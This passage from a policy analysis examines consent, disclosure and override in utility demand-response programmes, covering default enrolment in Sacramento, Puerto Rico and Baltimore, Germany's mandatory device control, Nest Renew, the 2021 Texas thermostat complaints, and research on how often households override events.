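Device-control programmes also struggle to get people to join. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026) says participation typically reaches at most about 10%, and recommends enrolling customers automatically when they buy or install a thermostat, charger or battery.

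In Puerto Rico's Customer Battery Energy Sharing programme, aggregators draw on home batteries when power plants cannot meet demand. The island had more than 170,000 home solar and battery systems, but only "a couple thousand" had joined the programme, according to a Sunrun executive quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Puerto Rico approves aggregated residential energy storage motion*. In 2025 the regulator let aggregators enrol eligible customers automatically. Sunrun notified its customers by email, with a link for opting out. The programme grew that year to about 50 megawatts over four hours, according to *Additional Auto Enrollment for 2026* (2026), a motion in which Sunrun, SunStrong and Tesla asked the regulator to let them enrol more customers. The regulator agreed in April 2026, on condition that customers receive notice beforehand, can leave at any time and can change how much charge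 their battery keeps in reserve.

The best argument for default enrolment is that somebody has to choose a default. Sacramento's customers had not chosen the standard tariff any more than the new one. If most people will keep whatever they are given, a utility might as well give them the option that works better for everyone, tell them about it and let them leave. Default enrolment also reaches people who would like the programme but would never get round to joining. The argument is particularly strong in Puerto Rico, where the alternative to using the batteries may be a blackout that affects the battery owners' neighbours.

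The argument works better for prices than for devices. Every customer must be on some tariff because a utility has to charge something for electricity, but it does not have to control anyone's air conditioner. The owner starts with the right to decide how their equipment runs, and default enrolment gives that right to someone else until the owner objects.

Inattention also has different consequences under critical-peak pricing and device control. A Sacramento household that ignored a critical-peak event and used the average 2.5 kilowatts for three hours paid about $5.60 for the electricity, but it kept control of its air conditioner and its house stayed cool. If a household in a device-control programme ignores an event, its house gets hotter because the utility cuts back the air conditioning.

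Default enrolment also brings in the people least likely to use the safeguards. In Sacramento, 42% of passive households had an online account with the utility before the trial, compared with 54% of active joiners and 52% of active leavers. People who do not read the notice about joining are unlikely to read the one about leaving, and they may not connect a warm room with a programme they never chose. The right to override or leave is the main protection that default enrolment offers, but it protects these people less than it protects those who signed up.

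After customers are enrolled by default, the programme's terms can also change by default. In June 2026, the *Joint Motion for Authorization to Increase the Default Enrolled Battery Capacity* (2026) asked the Puerto Rican regulator to let aggregators take a larger share of the battery from automatically enrolled customers. Many people buy a home battery to keep the lights on during an outage, and the programme discharges it on days when outages are more likely. Owners can raise their reserve, but a household that did nothing when the programme used a smaller share has not agreed to a larger one.

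Default enrolment can still be good policy where the effect on each household is small and leaving is easy. Its supporters should then defend it as a public measure with a right to object, and should not count everyone who did not object as a volunteer. European data protection law likewise does not treat silence or a pre-ticked box as consent to the use of personal data. Trust in whoever sets the default also matters. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that Sacramento's customers, who think well of their utility, may have taken the default as its recommendation. A utility with a worse reputation might get more refusals, or more resentment later.

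### Moving into somebody else's agreement

In Baltimore, the utility BGE tells customers who move into a home with a PeakRewards thermostat or switch that it has automatically enrolled them in the device-control programme at the 50% cycling level. It was the previous occupant who agreed to have the device installed.

BGE chose the mildest setting for these customers. The other levels are 75% and 100%, and 50% is the one it recommends to people with health concerns. New occupants also receive the summer bill credits. But they never chose any of this, and some of the rules make it difficult to correct:

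- To leave, a customer has to call a telephone line that is open from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday.
- Nobody can leave during an emergency event or the transition out of one, a restriction that caused much anger in a heat emergency in 2011.
- Since April 2020, anyone who leaves cannot come back.

The last rule exists because BGE closed the programme to new participants in April 2020. Moving house then became the only way in, so people could be enrolled without ever having heard of the programme. A customer who changes the name on their account also counts as a new occupant and goes back to 50% cycling until they phone to have their old setting restored. Since 50% is the lowest level on offer, this never gives BGE more control than the customer had agreed to, but it can undo their choice of a higher level.

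The ban on returning makes leaving a bigger decision than it needs to be, because a customer who is unsure about the programme cannot try a summer without it and then rejoin. The cautious choice is to stay, keep the credits and hope for mild weather, even for someone who would not have signed up in the first place.

Enrolment by moving house could, after enough years, turn a programme that began with volunteers into one made up largely of people who never volunteered. SMUD reports that about 20% of its residential customers move each year. If a fifth of the homes in a programme, chosen at random, changed occupants every year, two thirds would have a new occupant within five years. The real share would be lower, because some homes change occupants repeatedly while others keep the same ones for decades.

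BGE treats the permission as belonging to the device, whereas SMUD's price trial treated it as belonging to the customer. When a participating household moved, its participation ended, and SMUD did not enrol the people who moved in. A utility that follows SMUD's approach loses some participants and has to ask new occupants for permission. It has little excuse for not asking, because it already has to speak to them when they set up an electricity account, and they can easily answer one question then.

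### When the law requires control

In Germany, the owners of some new devices must let the local network operator limit their power use. Under section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, and rules from the Federal Network Agency that took effect in January 2024, operators can reduce the power going to newly installed heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and home batteries rated above 4.2 kilowatts. They may do this only when the local network is at risk of overload, and each device must still be able to draw at least 4.2 kilowatts. The rest of the household's electricity is unaffected. In return, owners pay lower network charges, and the operator may no longer refuse or delay connecting a device on the grounds that the network is too weak.

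A car charger limited to 4.2 kilowatts still adds about 20 kilometres of range an hour, so most drivers would notice little difference by morning. But the arrangement is not voluntary, even with the discount, because people can refuse only by not buying the device.

The rule can be legitimate without consent. Governments impose speed limits and building codes without asking each driver or builder, and justify them by public benefit, lawful procedure and limits on what officials may do. German network operators should have to meet the same standard. The guaranteed minimum therefore matters more than any consent form, since an owner who cannot leave needs to know how severe the control can be. On this point a German driver has a firmer assurance than a Baltimore customer, who can leave the programme but has no limit on the hours of control while in it.

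The law also avoids a problem in the California car-charging experiment, where the supplier could control a car only if its owner gave it access. But if a legislature requires everyone with a large new device to take part, it cannot then describe those owners as having chosen flexibility.

### Thermostats that adjust in the background

Energy Shift lies somewhere between a programme people sign up for and one they are enrolled in. In *As utility costs rise, can 'background' smart thermostats offer relief?*, an April 2026 report for the news site Canary Media, St. John writes that Renew Home uses the programme to adjust thermostats throughout the day for about 5 million customers across the United States. St. John writes that these households "opted into" it, which is broadly right but imprecise.

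Customers get Energy Shift when they join a service called Nest Renew. Google's *Sign up for Nest Renew* describes three ways to join: through a website, by accepting an invitation in the Google Home app, or while setting up a new thermostat. On the latest Nest thermostat, the enrolment screen appears after customers confirm their address. They can tap "Start savings" and then "Yes, I'm in", or tap "Reject savings". The standard shifts are on by default after they join, so customers who don't want them have to opt out by finding the setting and turning it off.

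The wording of the buttons also matters. Someone who wants to keep control of their thermostat has to reject savings, which sounds foolish, and the button does not mention temperature. The question is not neutral, though it is not deceptive either, since the customer can still decline with one tap.

Renew Home's *Demand Flexibility as Affordability Solution* (2026) reports that 75% of customers turn on Energy Shift while setting up their device, compared with enrolment of 10–20% in traditional programmes. People who buy a smart thermostat are not typical utility customers, and the company has an interest in a high figure. Even so, 75% is closer to the 96% who stayed on Sacramento's plan by default than to the 20% who joined when invited, perhaps because people setting up a new thermostat accept prompts in order to get it working.

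Some people do not remember agreeing to be enrolled. A Nest owner posting as jakegoat, in *ECO / We have adjusted your temperature*, complained that the thermostat kept changing its settings and that they had never requested Nest Renew. A support technician had told them that "you probably just clicked continue". The owner had solar panels and was happy to run the air conditioning at peak times, so the shifts were also no use to them. Another owner, tjbaldwin, in *Thermostat automatically adjusting temp; can't change setting*, had not knowingly signed up either and could not find the setting until a Google employee gave them instructions, which worked. Two forum posts cannot show how common this is. The technician may well be right, but a click is poor evidence of informed consent if a careful person cannot recall making it.

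Renew Home can fairly reply that it asks very little of customers. Its shifts last one or two hours and change the temperature by half a degree to two degrees Fahrenheit, compared with three or four degrees for three or four hours in a typical utility programme. The company's head of utility partnerships told a webinar that it aimed to make the adjustments "imperceptible". Customers can override any shift, and St. John reports that they can cancel whenever they want.

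If the company succeeds in this, few people will suffer, but customers who never notice the control will have no occasion to override it or to ask whether they still want it. Adjustments that have a trivial effect on comfort may together be worth a lot to someone else. In six test events in Arizona in 2025, about 28,500 homes with Energy Shift cut their use by an average of 1.1 kilowatts each, close to the 1.3 kilowatts that the local utility obtained from customers in its standard programme. The utility was considering paying Energy Shift customers to allow larger or more frequent adjustments. Under Renew Home's *Terms of Service* (2024), the company may pass rewards on to users, but they are "not entitled to any compensation or rewards". These terms cover added features, such as linking a utility account, while Google's terms cover Nest Renew itself.

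Small adjustments need less consent than large ones. A clear question during set-up would be enough for a one-degree shift. The current screens fall a little short of that. Adding a separate choice about whether utilities can trigger the shifts would fix the most serious omission.

### Getting in and getting out

European data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Device control programmes differ greatly in how well they meet that standard.

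| | What it takes to enter | What it takes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, new occupants | Moving in | A call in office hours; not during an emergency; no return |
| Puerto Rico, Sunrun's automatic enrolment | Nothing, after an emailed notice | An online form |
| Nest Renew | A few taps during set-up or in the app | A few taps in the app, or a longer route on the website |
| Germany, new large devices | Installing the device | No way to leave while using it |

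Among the programmes that people can leave, Baltimore does worst, since joining took no action and leaving took a phone call on a working day. Nest Renew does quite well, as Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features* lists about the same number of steps for enrolling and unenrolling in the app. Leaving the linked services is slower, because Renew Home's terms allow up to 45 days to process it. If adjustments continued for all that time, a customer who asked to leave in July could still be in the programme at the end of August.

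Joining and leaving differ more in who raises the question than in the number of taps. The set-up screen asks every new customer whether to join, while they are already making choices about their thermostat. No screen asks whether they want to leave, so they have to think of it themselves, learn the name of the service and look for the setting, as the two Nest owners on the forum did.

A reminder can make up for some of this. SMUD sent one to participants before the second summer of the Sacramento trial, which caused a statistically significant increase in departures from the default groups. Most households still stayed, but some that had been on the plan only through inattention evidently decided to leave once reminded. A utility that controls devices could send a similar reminder each spring, with a link for leaving, at very little cost.

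A stricter rule would end the permission each year unless the household renewed it. This would bring standing permission much closer to real consent, but it would also remove most of the passive households, which supplied more than half of the default group's savings in Sacramento. That loss is a fair measure of how much programmes that enrolled people without asking depend on households that never agreed to take part.

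## Disclosure: what people were told, and what they remembered

People can override an action, or withdraw permission for it, only if they know about it. A company that controls a device can inform its customers at three points. At sign-up, it can state what it may do to the device and how often. Before an event, it can tell them what it is about to do. Afterwards, it can show them a record of what it did and on whose instructions.

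Terms help people decide whether to join. Notice gives them time to close the blinds, go out or override the event before the house warms up. A record lets them find out why the bedroom was hot and decide whether to let it happen again. People often call all three "disclosure", so a customer who complains about having no warning may be told that they accepted the terms, which is roughly the answer many Texans got in June 2021.

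### A test event in Houston

In mid-June ERCOT, the state's grid operator, asked Texans to save electricity until Friday 18 June because demand was high and many generators were down for repairs, according to KFYO's *Some Texans Smart Thermostats are Being Raised Remotely*. CenterPoint Energy, a Houston-area utility, held a test event from 2 to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 16 June, one of two it ran each year, according to its statement in KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021). Texas law prevents CenterPoint from offering programmes directly to households, so it notified the aggregator EnergyHub, which changed the setpoints on enrolled thermostats.

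Brandon English's wife and daughters, the younger three months old, were taking an afternoon nap in Deer Park, near Houston. English told a television reporter, in KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'*, that the house had reached 78°F by the time they woke. Soon afterwards his wife got a phone alert, and the family learned that someone had changed the thermostat remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event". English unenrolled as soon as he found out.

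The date and length match CenterPoint's test, so the family probably got hot because of that test rather than an emergency. English also said his wife had turned the thermostat right down at 2:30, half an hour after the test began. If so, she overrode the event before she knew about it. The house was still hot when he came home from work.

In Galveston, Karen Rogers's daughter noticed the thermostat going up by itself. Rogers looked for an explanation and found an activity log, which listed an energy-saving event that the utility had started. She left the programme too. She told KPRC 2 that she doubted the event had helped, because the family then used more electricity to cool the house again.

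A thread on a Houston Reddit board about the adjustments drew 140 comments, according to the Star-Telegram's *Is your electric company remotely adjusting your thermostat?*, published a year later. One user counted eight cases among family and friends. Such complaints show that some people were surprised, but they can't establish what share of participants were, because those who remembered joining had little reason to post.

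### What they had agreed to

The programme was called Smart Savers Texas. Thermostat owners usually received an offer by email or in an app, and accepted it by clicking "Sign Me Up". This let EnergyHub raise their setpoint by up to 4°F, and each event they took part in earned them an entry in a draw for $5,000. The Star-Telegram reported that adjustments lasted one to four hours and happened two to eight times a summer. Participants could override any event from the thermostat or the app, or leave the programme. EnergyHub said they could do so at any time, though in 2022 one Texan complained on TikTok that they could not lower the temperature on a Nest thermostat.

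The contract was looser than this description. The 2021 version of EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* for owners of Lux thermostats estimated up to eight events but set "no limit to the number of adjustments per season". Tests were also unlimited and could happen at any time, and the terms set no maximum temperature change. EnergyHub could also re-enrol participants automatically the following year. English's thermostat came with a home security system, so the family may have accepted a slightly different version.

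The Lux terms omitted a reassuring detail, the four-degree limit, which EnergyHub gave to reporters and repeats in its *Power Savers Texas FAQ*, written for the programme's successor. Three years after the complaints, the programme had a new name, but its contract was much the same. The 2024 version of EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions*, for Alarm.com thermostats, still sets no limit on events or tests.

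Under the terms, customers authorised EnergyHub to send them notifications about adjustments, but EnergyHub did not promise to send any. In 2022 the Star-Telegram reported that customers "may be alerted" by text, email or app, depending on their device.

The terms disclosed more about money, because a Texas rule required it. EnergyHub received roughly $12 to $40 for each kilowatt of reduction. A home that cut its use by one kilowatt could therefore earn the company about as much as Sacramento pays its participants each year. The household got a chance in the draw and perhaps a lower bill.

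### "Without their permission"

On 28 June the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that Texas power companies had raised people's thermostats during a heatwave "without their permission". In *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, Mulder (2021) fact-checked this claim for PolitiFact and rated it false.

| Carlson's claim | What PolitiFact established |
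|---|---|
| Power companies did it | Some utilities adjust thermostats themselves; in Smart Savers Texas, EnergyHub did |
| They raised temperatures automatically in a heatwave | They did so in enrolled homes, by up to 4°F, in heat that was not unusual for June |
| They had no permission | Customers had agreed to the terms, could override any event and could leave |

Erika Diamond, an EnergyHub vice president, told Mulder that every customer signed up through an app that presented the terms, then received one email confirming the application and another accepting or rejecting it. Carlson's guest on the programme, Chuck DeVore of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, also conceded to Mulder that people have to give permission, but complained that most do not read the small print.

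The rating is fair, because Carlson's claim about permission was wrong. But the finding is based on EnergyHub's account of its usual process, and Mulder acknowledges that it is unclear why the English family didn't know about the programme. The security company had installed their thermostat a few years earlier, so they could have forgotten a few taps and two emails. One adult can also accept the terms for everyone in the house, including people who never see them.

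Gizmodo's *Texas Power Companies Are Remotely Raising Temperatures on Residents’ Smart Thermostats* reported that several customers had agreed "unknowingly" and had not read the fine print. FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* told viewers that "while you might not remember, you gave permission". Both treat the surprise mainly as the customer's lapse, but the programme's season ran from June to September, so many participants had gone months without an event to remind them that they had joined. Pointing to their consent is a reasonable answer to someone who claims never to have agreed, but a poor one to a parent who wanted to know at one o'clock that the house would be warm by half past two. EnergyHub could have given that warning without changing how people join.

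### When joining required an installer

In an older air-conditioner programme, someone had to come to the house to fit a switch. Gehrts (2021), in *Are your smart thermostat DR programs taking customers by surprise?*, argues that this left "no mistaking" that the customer had joined, and that utilities enrolling people remotely must do more to make sure they understand. Gehrts, who wrote for the utility research firm E Source soon after the Texas complaints, also criticises utilities that advertise a free thermostat but gloss over the enrolment that comes with accepting it.

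People can hardly make such an appointment without thinking about it, as with the electricians' visits in the Canadian experiment. They may also have to explain the new box to their family.

The reply is that the old switches gave people almost no information after sign-up. They had no screen, and Gehrts notes that many participants in air-conditioning programmes complained to their utilities that they learned of an event only when the house became uncomfortable. A connected thermostat can announce the event, show that it is under way and let the customer cancel it with a tap. On this view, customers lost a memorable sign-up but gained information and control when they need them.

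An installer's visit is also a limited safeguard. It helps only if the programme is the reason for the visit, and even then people may forget the details. The English family's installer came to fit a security system. In Maryland, some participants who had switches on their air conditioners later forgot which cycling level they had chosen.

The newer safeguards have a similar weakness, because they depend on people seeing the messages. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested automatic thermostat control in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025 (*Beyond Automation*). One group had new thermostats professionally installed, yet none of the people interviewed from that group had seen the notices on the thermostat or in the app.

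*Load Flexibility* (Sanguinetti, Alston-Stepnitz and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same with emails. The researchers interviewed 11 people who had lived or worked with automatically controlled equipment. Those with thermostats had received the emails about the trial and followed the set-up instructions, but nearly all were unfamiliar with the terms "load flexibility" and "demand response". None had watched a five-minute video explaining the tests. One wanted a phone call to check that they had understood. Participants generally asked for more information about upcoming tests but made little use of what they had. The sample is tiny. About half the homes in the thermostat trial belonged to friends, relatives or colleagues of the technology team, or to people they referred, and these participants should have been easier to inform than most customers.

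Remote enrolment therefore removed something useful, and notices replace it only when companies send them and people read them. EnergyHub's confirmation emails required no action. If the company had asked customers to reply before it enrolled them, it would have lost some participants, but the rest would have been much more likely to know they had joined.

### What gets people to sign up

Sign-up pages concentrate on rewards. In *Flex Appeal* (2026), Sanguinetti, Searl and colleagues examined the main web pages of 51 programmes, 49 of them American. Every page mentioned a financial benefit for the household. Two thirds said customers would keep some control, for example by overriding events, but only 22% mentioned notifications or similar information and 8% mentioned feedback. Programmes may provide these things without advertising them, and the researchers did not follow links to further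 pages.

A Canadian trial helps explain the emphasis on money. In 2024, Hydro One, a largely rural utility in Ontario, sent customers different invitations to its thermostat programme, myEnergy Rewards. Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026), from a research collaboration under the International Energy Agency, reports the results. Researchers randomly assigned postcodes in Hydro One's priority areas to one of three postcards, which highlighted the financial reward, the environmental benefits or how easy a smart thermostat is to use. Customers who had given an email address also got a matching email. A fourth group, in other areas, received nothing.

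| Message | Customers | Enrolled, whole group | Enrolled, if also emailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reward | 34,837 | 0.070% | 0.118% |
| Environmental benefits | 34,531 | 0.027% | 0.046% |
| Ease of use | 33,302 | 0.043% | 0.059% |
| None (other areas) | 29,982 | 0.027% | – |

The reward message did best, but only 0.070% of its group enrolled, or about 24 households. Many recipients could not have joined, because they lacked central air conditioning or a smart thermostat. An appendix gives a higher count of 187 enrolments among 98,233 treated households, or 0.19%, and the report does not explain the difference. On either count, fewer than one household in 500 signed up.

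The comparison between messages is more reliable than the comparison with customers who received nothing, because the untreated areas were different to begin with. Over a 13-month period that began well before the trial, about 1.6% of households in the untreated areas enrolled, compared with 0.5% in the areas that got postcards. Users TCP also says that adding an email to the postcard improved results, but people who give a utility their email address may be more interested in its offers.

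So few people enrolled that the researchers could not credibly estimate the programme's effect on total electricity use. They could measure electricity use during events by including households that had joined at other times. Participants used about 35% less than households outside the programme in the first hour of an event, 30% less in the second and 20% less in the third. They used more just before and after events, and their total for the day did not measurably change.

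The trial gives marketers a reason to lead with money. It does not show that plain disclosure would deter people, because none of the three messages focused on what Hydro One would do to the thermostat. A fourth postcard stating the number of events, the size of the temperature change and how to cancel would have tested that directly.

### Whether notice leads to more overrides

Advance notice could increase or reduce overrides. People who expect a warm house can plan around it and may be less alarmed when it comes. But a notice also reminds them that they can refuse, and alerts those who would otherwise have missed the event.

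The evidence on disclosure is thin. In the Canadian experiment, every household that had events got the same advance notices, so nobody can tell whether overrides would have been as rare without them.

*Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) uses thermostat data from a ten-day heatwave in California in 2022. The grid operator issued daily appeals to save electricity, mostly through social media and messages to subscribers. On the seventh day, at 5:48 p.m., the state sent an emergency alert to 27 million mobile phones. Automated events raised enrolled households' setpoints by an extra 0.36°F on average before the alert and an extra 1.07°F after it. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer overrides.

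This is decent evidence that people tolerate more when they know the reason and believe it is serious. It is weaker evidence about the effect of routine notices, because the alert warned of power cuts and came after the first evening's event hours had begun. The ordinary appeals are closer to routine notices, and their effect on households without automation faded within about three days.

The Californian homes produced an opposite result, but notifications may not explain it. In spring 2025 Bourg and colleagues changed the setpoint every hour to follow electricity prices, so participants received up to seven notifications in a single control period. Thermostats rejected the signals more often than in any other season of the study, and the researchers attributed this partly to notification fatigue. But the hourly temperature changes could have annoyed people by themselves. The researchers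 also reported that this brand of thermostat rejected signals only when it was not in cooling mode, and that rejections were more common in mild weather. The test took place in May, so some of the thermostats may have been off.

A more general explanation might also help. At a university cooling plant that Sanguinetti and colleagues studied, managers had told the operators little about the purpose of a new automatic control system. Administrative staff thought that involving the operators earlier would have reduced overrides. This is plausible, since the staff knew the plant, but nobody tested it.

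To settle the question, a utility could send notices to a random half of its participants and compare overrides. Even if notice increased overrides, that would not be a good reason to withhold it. Someone who overrides after a warning has decided that the event does not suit them that day, and a programme that depends on their not finding out takes advantage of their ignorance. Large programmes can also give extensive notice. CPS Energy in San Antonio, which had about 150,000 participants in 2021, told Mulder that it sent alerts to phones and thermostats, posted on social media and made announcements on local television.

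### Finding out afterwards

A record matters most to people who missed the notice or did not feel the event. Parks Associates found that 35% of consumers barely noticed a difference when their utility called an event. A short message the next morning would at least tell them that one had happened.

People who do notice something can easily misjudge it. Sanguinetti and colleagues found that participants' perceptions during the tests did not always match the measurements. A household might mistake an event for a broken air conditioner, or the reverse. The complaints in Texas would have been hard to investigate from memory alone, and Rogers solved hers only by finding the log.

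The utility's name appeared in the log, but that was not enough to identify the programme. CenterPoint had called the event, EnergyHub had carried it out, and the customer had joined through a thermostat or security company. The same programme was called Smart Savers Texas for some customers, Rush Hour Rewards for Nest owners and "Give Back, Get Back" for people with ecobee or Alarm.com devices. A customer who searched for the wrong name could easily conclude that they had never signed up.

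A more useful record would include the programme's name as it appeared at sign-up, the company that ordered the event, the old and new setpoints, the date the household enrolled and a link for leaving the programme. The companies already hold this information because they need it to run the event. The enrolment date would also help with disputes like the one in Deer Park, because a family that did not remember joining could at least see when someone had accepted the terms.

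## Override: how often people take back control, and why

A household in a device-control programme can take back control in several ways. It can override an event, either by declining it after seeing the notice or by changing the setpoint while the event is under way. It can also turn the feature down so that every later adjustment is gentler, which narrows the permission without ending it, or it can unenrol.

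In practice these actions overlap. When someone changes the temperature by hand on an ecobee thermostat, the new setting becomes a "hold", which normally lasts until the next scheduled change. The owner can also make the hold indefinite, so a single override can replace the schedule for months. Researchers distinguish between these actions in different ways, which is one reason published override rates range from about 5% to 35%.

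### Two experiments with smart thermostats

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested whether smart thermostats save energy. They recruited 1,385 volunteer households in California and randomly chose some to receive a free Honeywell thermostat, which the owner could program and adjust remotely. The others kept their existing thermostats. Over 18 months, the new thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant. Engineering estimates for similar Californian homes had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas.

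The thermostats' records suggest why the savings that engineers had predicted did not appear. On average, people programmed schedules in line with official advice on saving energy, but they overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually for a setting that used more energy. When Brandon and colleagues compared the control group with only those households that had chosen efficient settings, they found the predicted savings. They warn against treating this as cause and effect, because people who choose efficient settings may differ from other people in many ways.

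Blonz and colleagues ran their experiment in Ontario in the summer of 2019, with people who had owned an ecobee thermostat for at least a year. Ecobee was introducing a software package called eco+, which included a feature that cools the house before electricity gets expensive and lets it warm up afterwards. The researchers randomly selected 1,319 of 2,133 households to receive an invitation. About 80% of those invited enrolled in eco+. But the price-following feature also required households to enter their utility and tariff, and only 367 did so and activated it.

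In these homes, the feature raised the setpoint by an average of 1.7°F between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when prices were highest. Air conditioners ran 7.3 fewer minutes per hour during that period, a cut of 88%. Households overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days.

Most of them also kept their original software setting. A slider from 1 to 5 determined how far the feature could move the temperature. The default was 4, and 1 turned the feature off. In late January 2020, 72% of the 1,151 enrolled households still had the setting they chose at the start. Seventy-six households, or 7%, had moved the slider to 1, and another 100 had chosen 1 during setup. Of the 318 that changed their setting, 45% raised it, giving the software more control.

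These figures are weaker evidence about the price-following feature than they seem. The 5% rate covers all 2,133 households, most of which never had the feature, and it includes people overriding their own schedules. It was already about 5% before ecobee sent the invitations. The slider figures appear to cover everyone who enrolled in eco+, including the majority who never activated price-following and so had less to object to.

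Run time gives firmer evidence that overrides did little to reduce the savings. The feature had no effect on the setpoint in hours when somebody had overridden the thermostat, but those hours were too rare to affect the average saving in run time, which was 7.28 minutes an hour with them included and 7.26 without them.

### Why one experiment found so many overrides and the other so few

An average of 1.7 overrides a day is 34 times as many as one every twenty days, but much of the gap comes from how the two teams counted. Brandon and colleagues counted overrides at any hour and in any season. Blonz and colleagues counted at most one override a day, and only on summer weekdays when somebody lowered the setpoint between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. and no hold was already in force at 10 a.m.

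If the Californian overrides were spread evenly through the day, about 0.43 would fall in any six-hour period, still more than eight times the Ontario rate. A third study, *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019), helps to narrow the gap further. It used records that ecobee owners agreed to share, the same source that Blonz and colleagues used. People living alone changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day, and 58% of their changes in the cooling season increased energy use. A quarter of 0.9, multiplied by 58%, gives 0.13 energy-increasing changes in six hours. This figure is rough, because people don't spread their changes evenly and the study left out homes with fewer than ten manual changes. But it suggests that ecobee owners are not unusually passive.

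The 10 a.m. rule also meant that many days with a manual hold could not count as override days. Before the Ontario experiment began, thermostats were held at a temperature somebody had set by hand for about 20 minutes of the average daytime hour.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Brandon and colleagues compared people with a smart thermostat to people with an ordinary one, who could also adjust the temperature when they liked. Blonz and colleagues compared smart thermostats with and without a feature that follows prices. It is quite possible that a smart thermostat saves nothing over an ordinary one, but that adding this feature saves something.

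The automation also differed. In California, any saving depended on a schedule that the household wrote and had to live with all year. In Ontario, the software made a small change for six hours on summer weekdays, when many people were out. Customers had a reason to accept the change because electricity cost them more in those hours. They had also agreed to share their data and then accepted an invitation, which probably selected people comfortable with this kind of software. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

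Like the Ontario feature, a utility's event is short and comes from outside the household. But utilities call events on the hottest days and commonly raise the setpoint by three or four degrees. That should lead to more overrides than in Ontario, and studies of events do find more.

### Where "up to 30%" comes from

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019 and found an overall override rate of 12.9%. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. Other studies report higher figures. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which also uses shared ecobee data, found that users overrode 35% of the control. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response* simulated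 winter events with data from 701 Quebec households and found overrides in about 21% of them.

A commonly quoted figure is that up to 30% of households in direct load control programmes override events. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) give this figure in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, citing a 2017 evaluation by the consultancy Navigant of a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts. Kane and Sharma cite the same evaluation but add that the 30% was for an eight-hour event and that the figure for a three-hour event was 10%. Both figures include households that opted out of the event, as well as those that got hot and changed the setpoint.

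Most of the difference between 10% and 30% comes from the length of the event. If the same share of the remaining homes drops out every hour, a programme that loses 10% of homes in three hours loses about 3.5% an hour, and one that loses 30% in eight hours loses about 4.4%. The 12.9% rate that Sarran and colleagues found works out at about 4.5% an hour for a three-hour event. These hourly rates are fairly close. A planner who applied the 30% figure to an ordinary afternoon event would expect two or three times too many overrides.

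The Worcester events were also demanding in other ways. National Grid (2016), the utility that ran the pilot, reported in slides on its first year that it had raised thermostats by three to four degrees and that 17 of the 20 event days were consecutive. Even so, National Grid (2017) reported 98% retention after two years. Customers can override an event without leaving the pilot, but the 98% doesn't show that those who overrode were happy to stay. It covers everyone in the pilot, which enrolled customers in new price plans by default, and only about a tenth of them had any of the utility's equipment at home.

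### Where "nearly half" comes from

In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026) repeat another common claim, that overrides lose "nearly half of potential load reductions" in direct load control. They cite two works. Kane and Sharma's paper does not contain the figure and explains that its data included too few events to draw conclusions from. The other is a 2021 paper by Huchuk and colleagues, so if the figure has an earlier source, it must be there.

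*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* (2022) measured a figure of the same size in Southern California Edison's 2019 thermostat programme. Across 403 ecobee thermostats, about 15% of participants overrode an event, which cut the saving in cooling energy by 50%. Overrides reduced the saving least in the first hour. By the last hour, they had raised the group's consumption above what it would have been with no event.

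It may seem odd that 15% of homes could undo half of the saving. The explanation is the extra electricity that an overriding home uses to cool down again. The size of this effect is easy to work out for 1,000 homes that would each save an amount *s* if nobody overrode. If 150 of them override and use *x* more than normal, the total saving falls by half when

850s − 150x = 500s, so x ≈ 2.3s

Each overriding home's extra electricity use, averaged over the whole event, would therefore have to be more than twice what a compliant home saves. If *s* were 0.70 kilowatts, the average in Sacramento's four-hour events of 2024, *x* would be about 1.6 kilowatts. A 3-kilowatt air conditioner adds roughly that much when it goes from running half the time to running constantly. But to average that much over the whole event, it would have to run constantly from the first minute, and these homes had been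 saving electricity until somebody overrode the event. A loss of half is therefore near the limit of what is possible under this simple arithmetic. It becomes more plausible if Edison's savings per home were small, or if the homes that overrode were those that could have saved the most.

Sarran and colleagues found that overrides did much less damage. The share of the expected reduction lost to overrides was about equal to the override rate, which would make it around 13%. Overriding homes lost their own saving but did little further harm. Both results depend on assumptions about the equipment, because these thermostats record how long the air conditioner ran and not how much electricity it used. Sarran and colleagues had about sixteen times as many thermostats, so their figure is the safer one for an ordinary three-hour event, and "nearly half" is better treated as a result from one programme.

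Some of the confusion arises because "half" can refer to two different quantities. Grid planners care less about energy saved than about how much conventional generating capacity a programme can replace without making blackouts more likely, which they call its effective load-carrying capability and express as a percentage. In the Edison study, overrides halved the energy saving but lowered this capability from 34% to 25%, a loss of about a quarter. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, 2023) combined override records with models of homes and of the Californian power system. It found that overrides would hardly matter in one-hour events, but could remove 60% of the programme's reliability value in events lasting three or four hours.

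Savings in the Hydro One and Sacramento programmes also shrank as events went on, but the hourly totals don't show how much of the decline came from overrides and how much from air conditioners restarting at the higher setpoint.

### Homes, hours and summers

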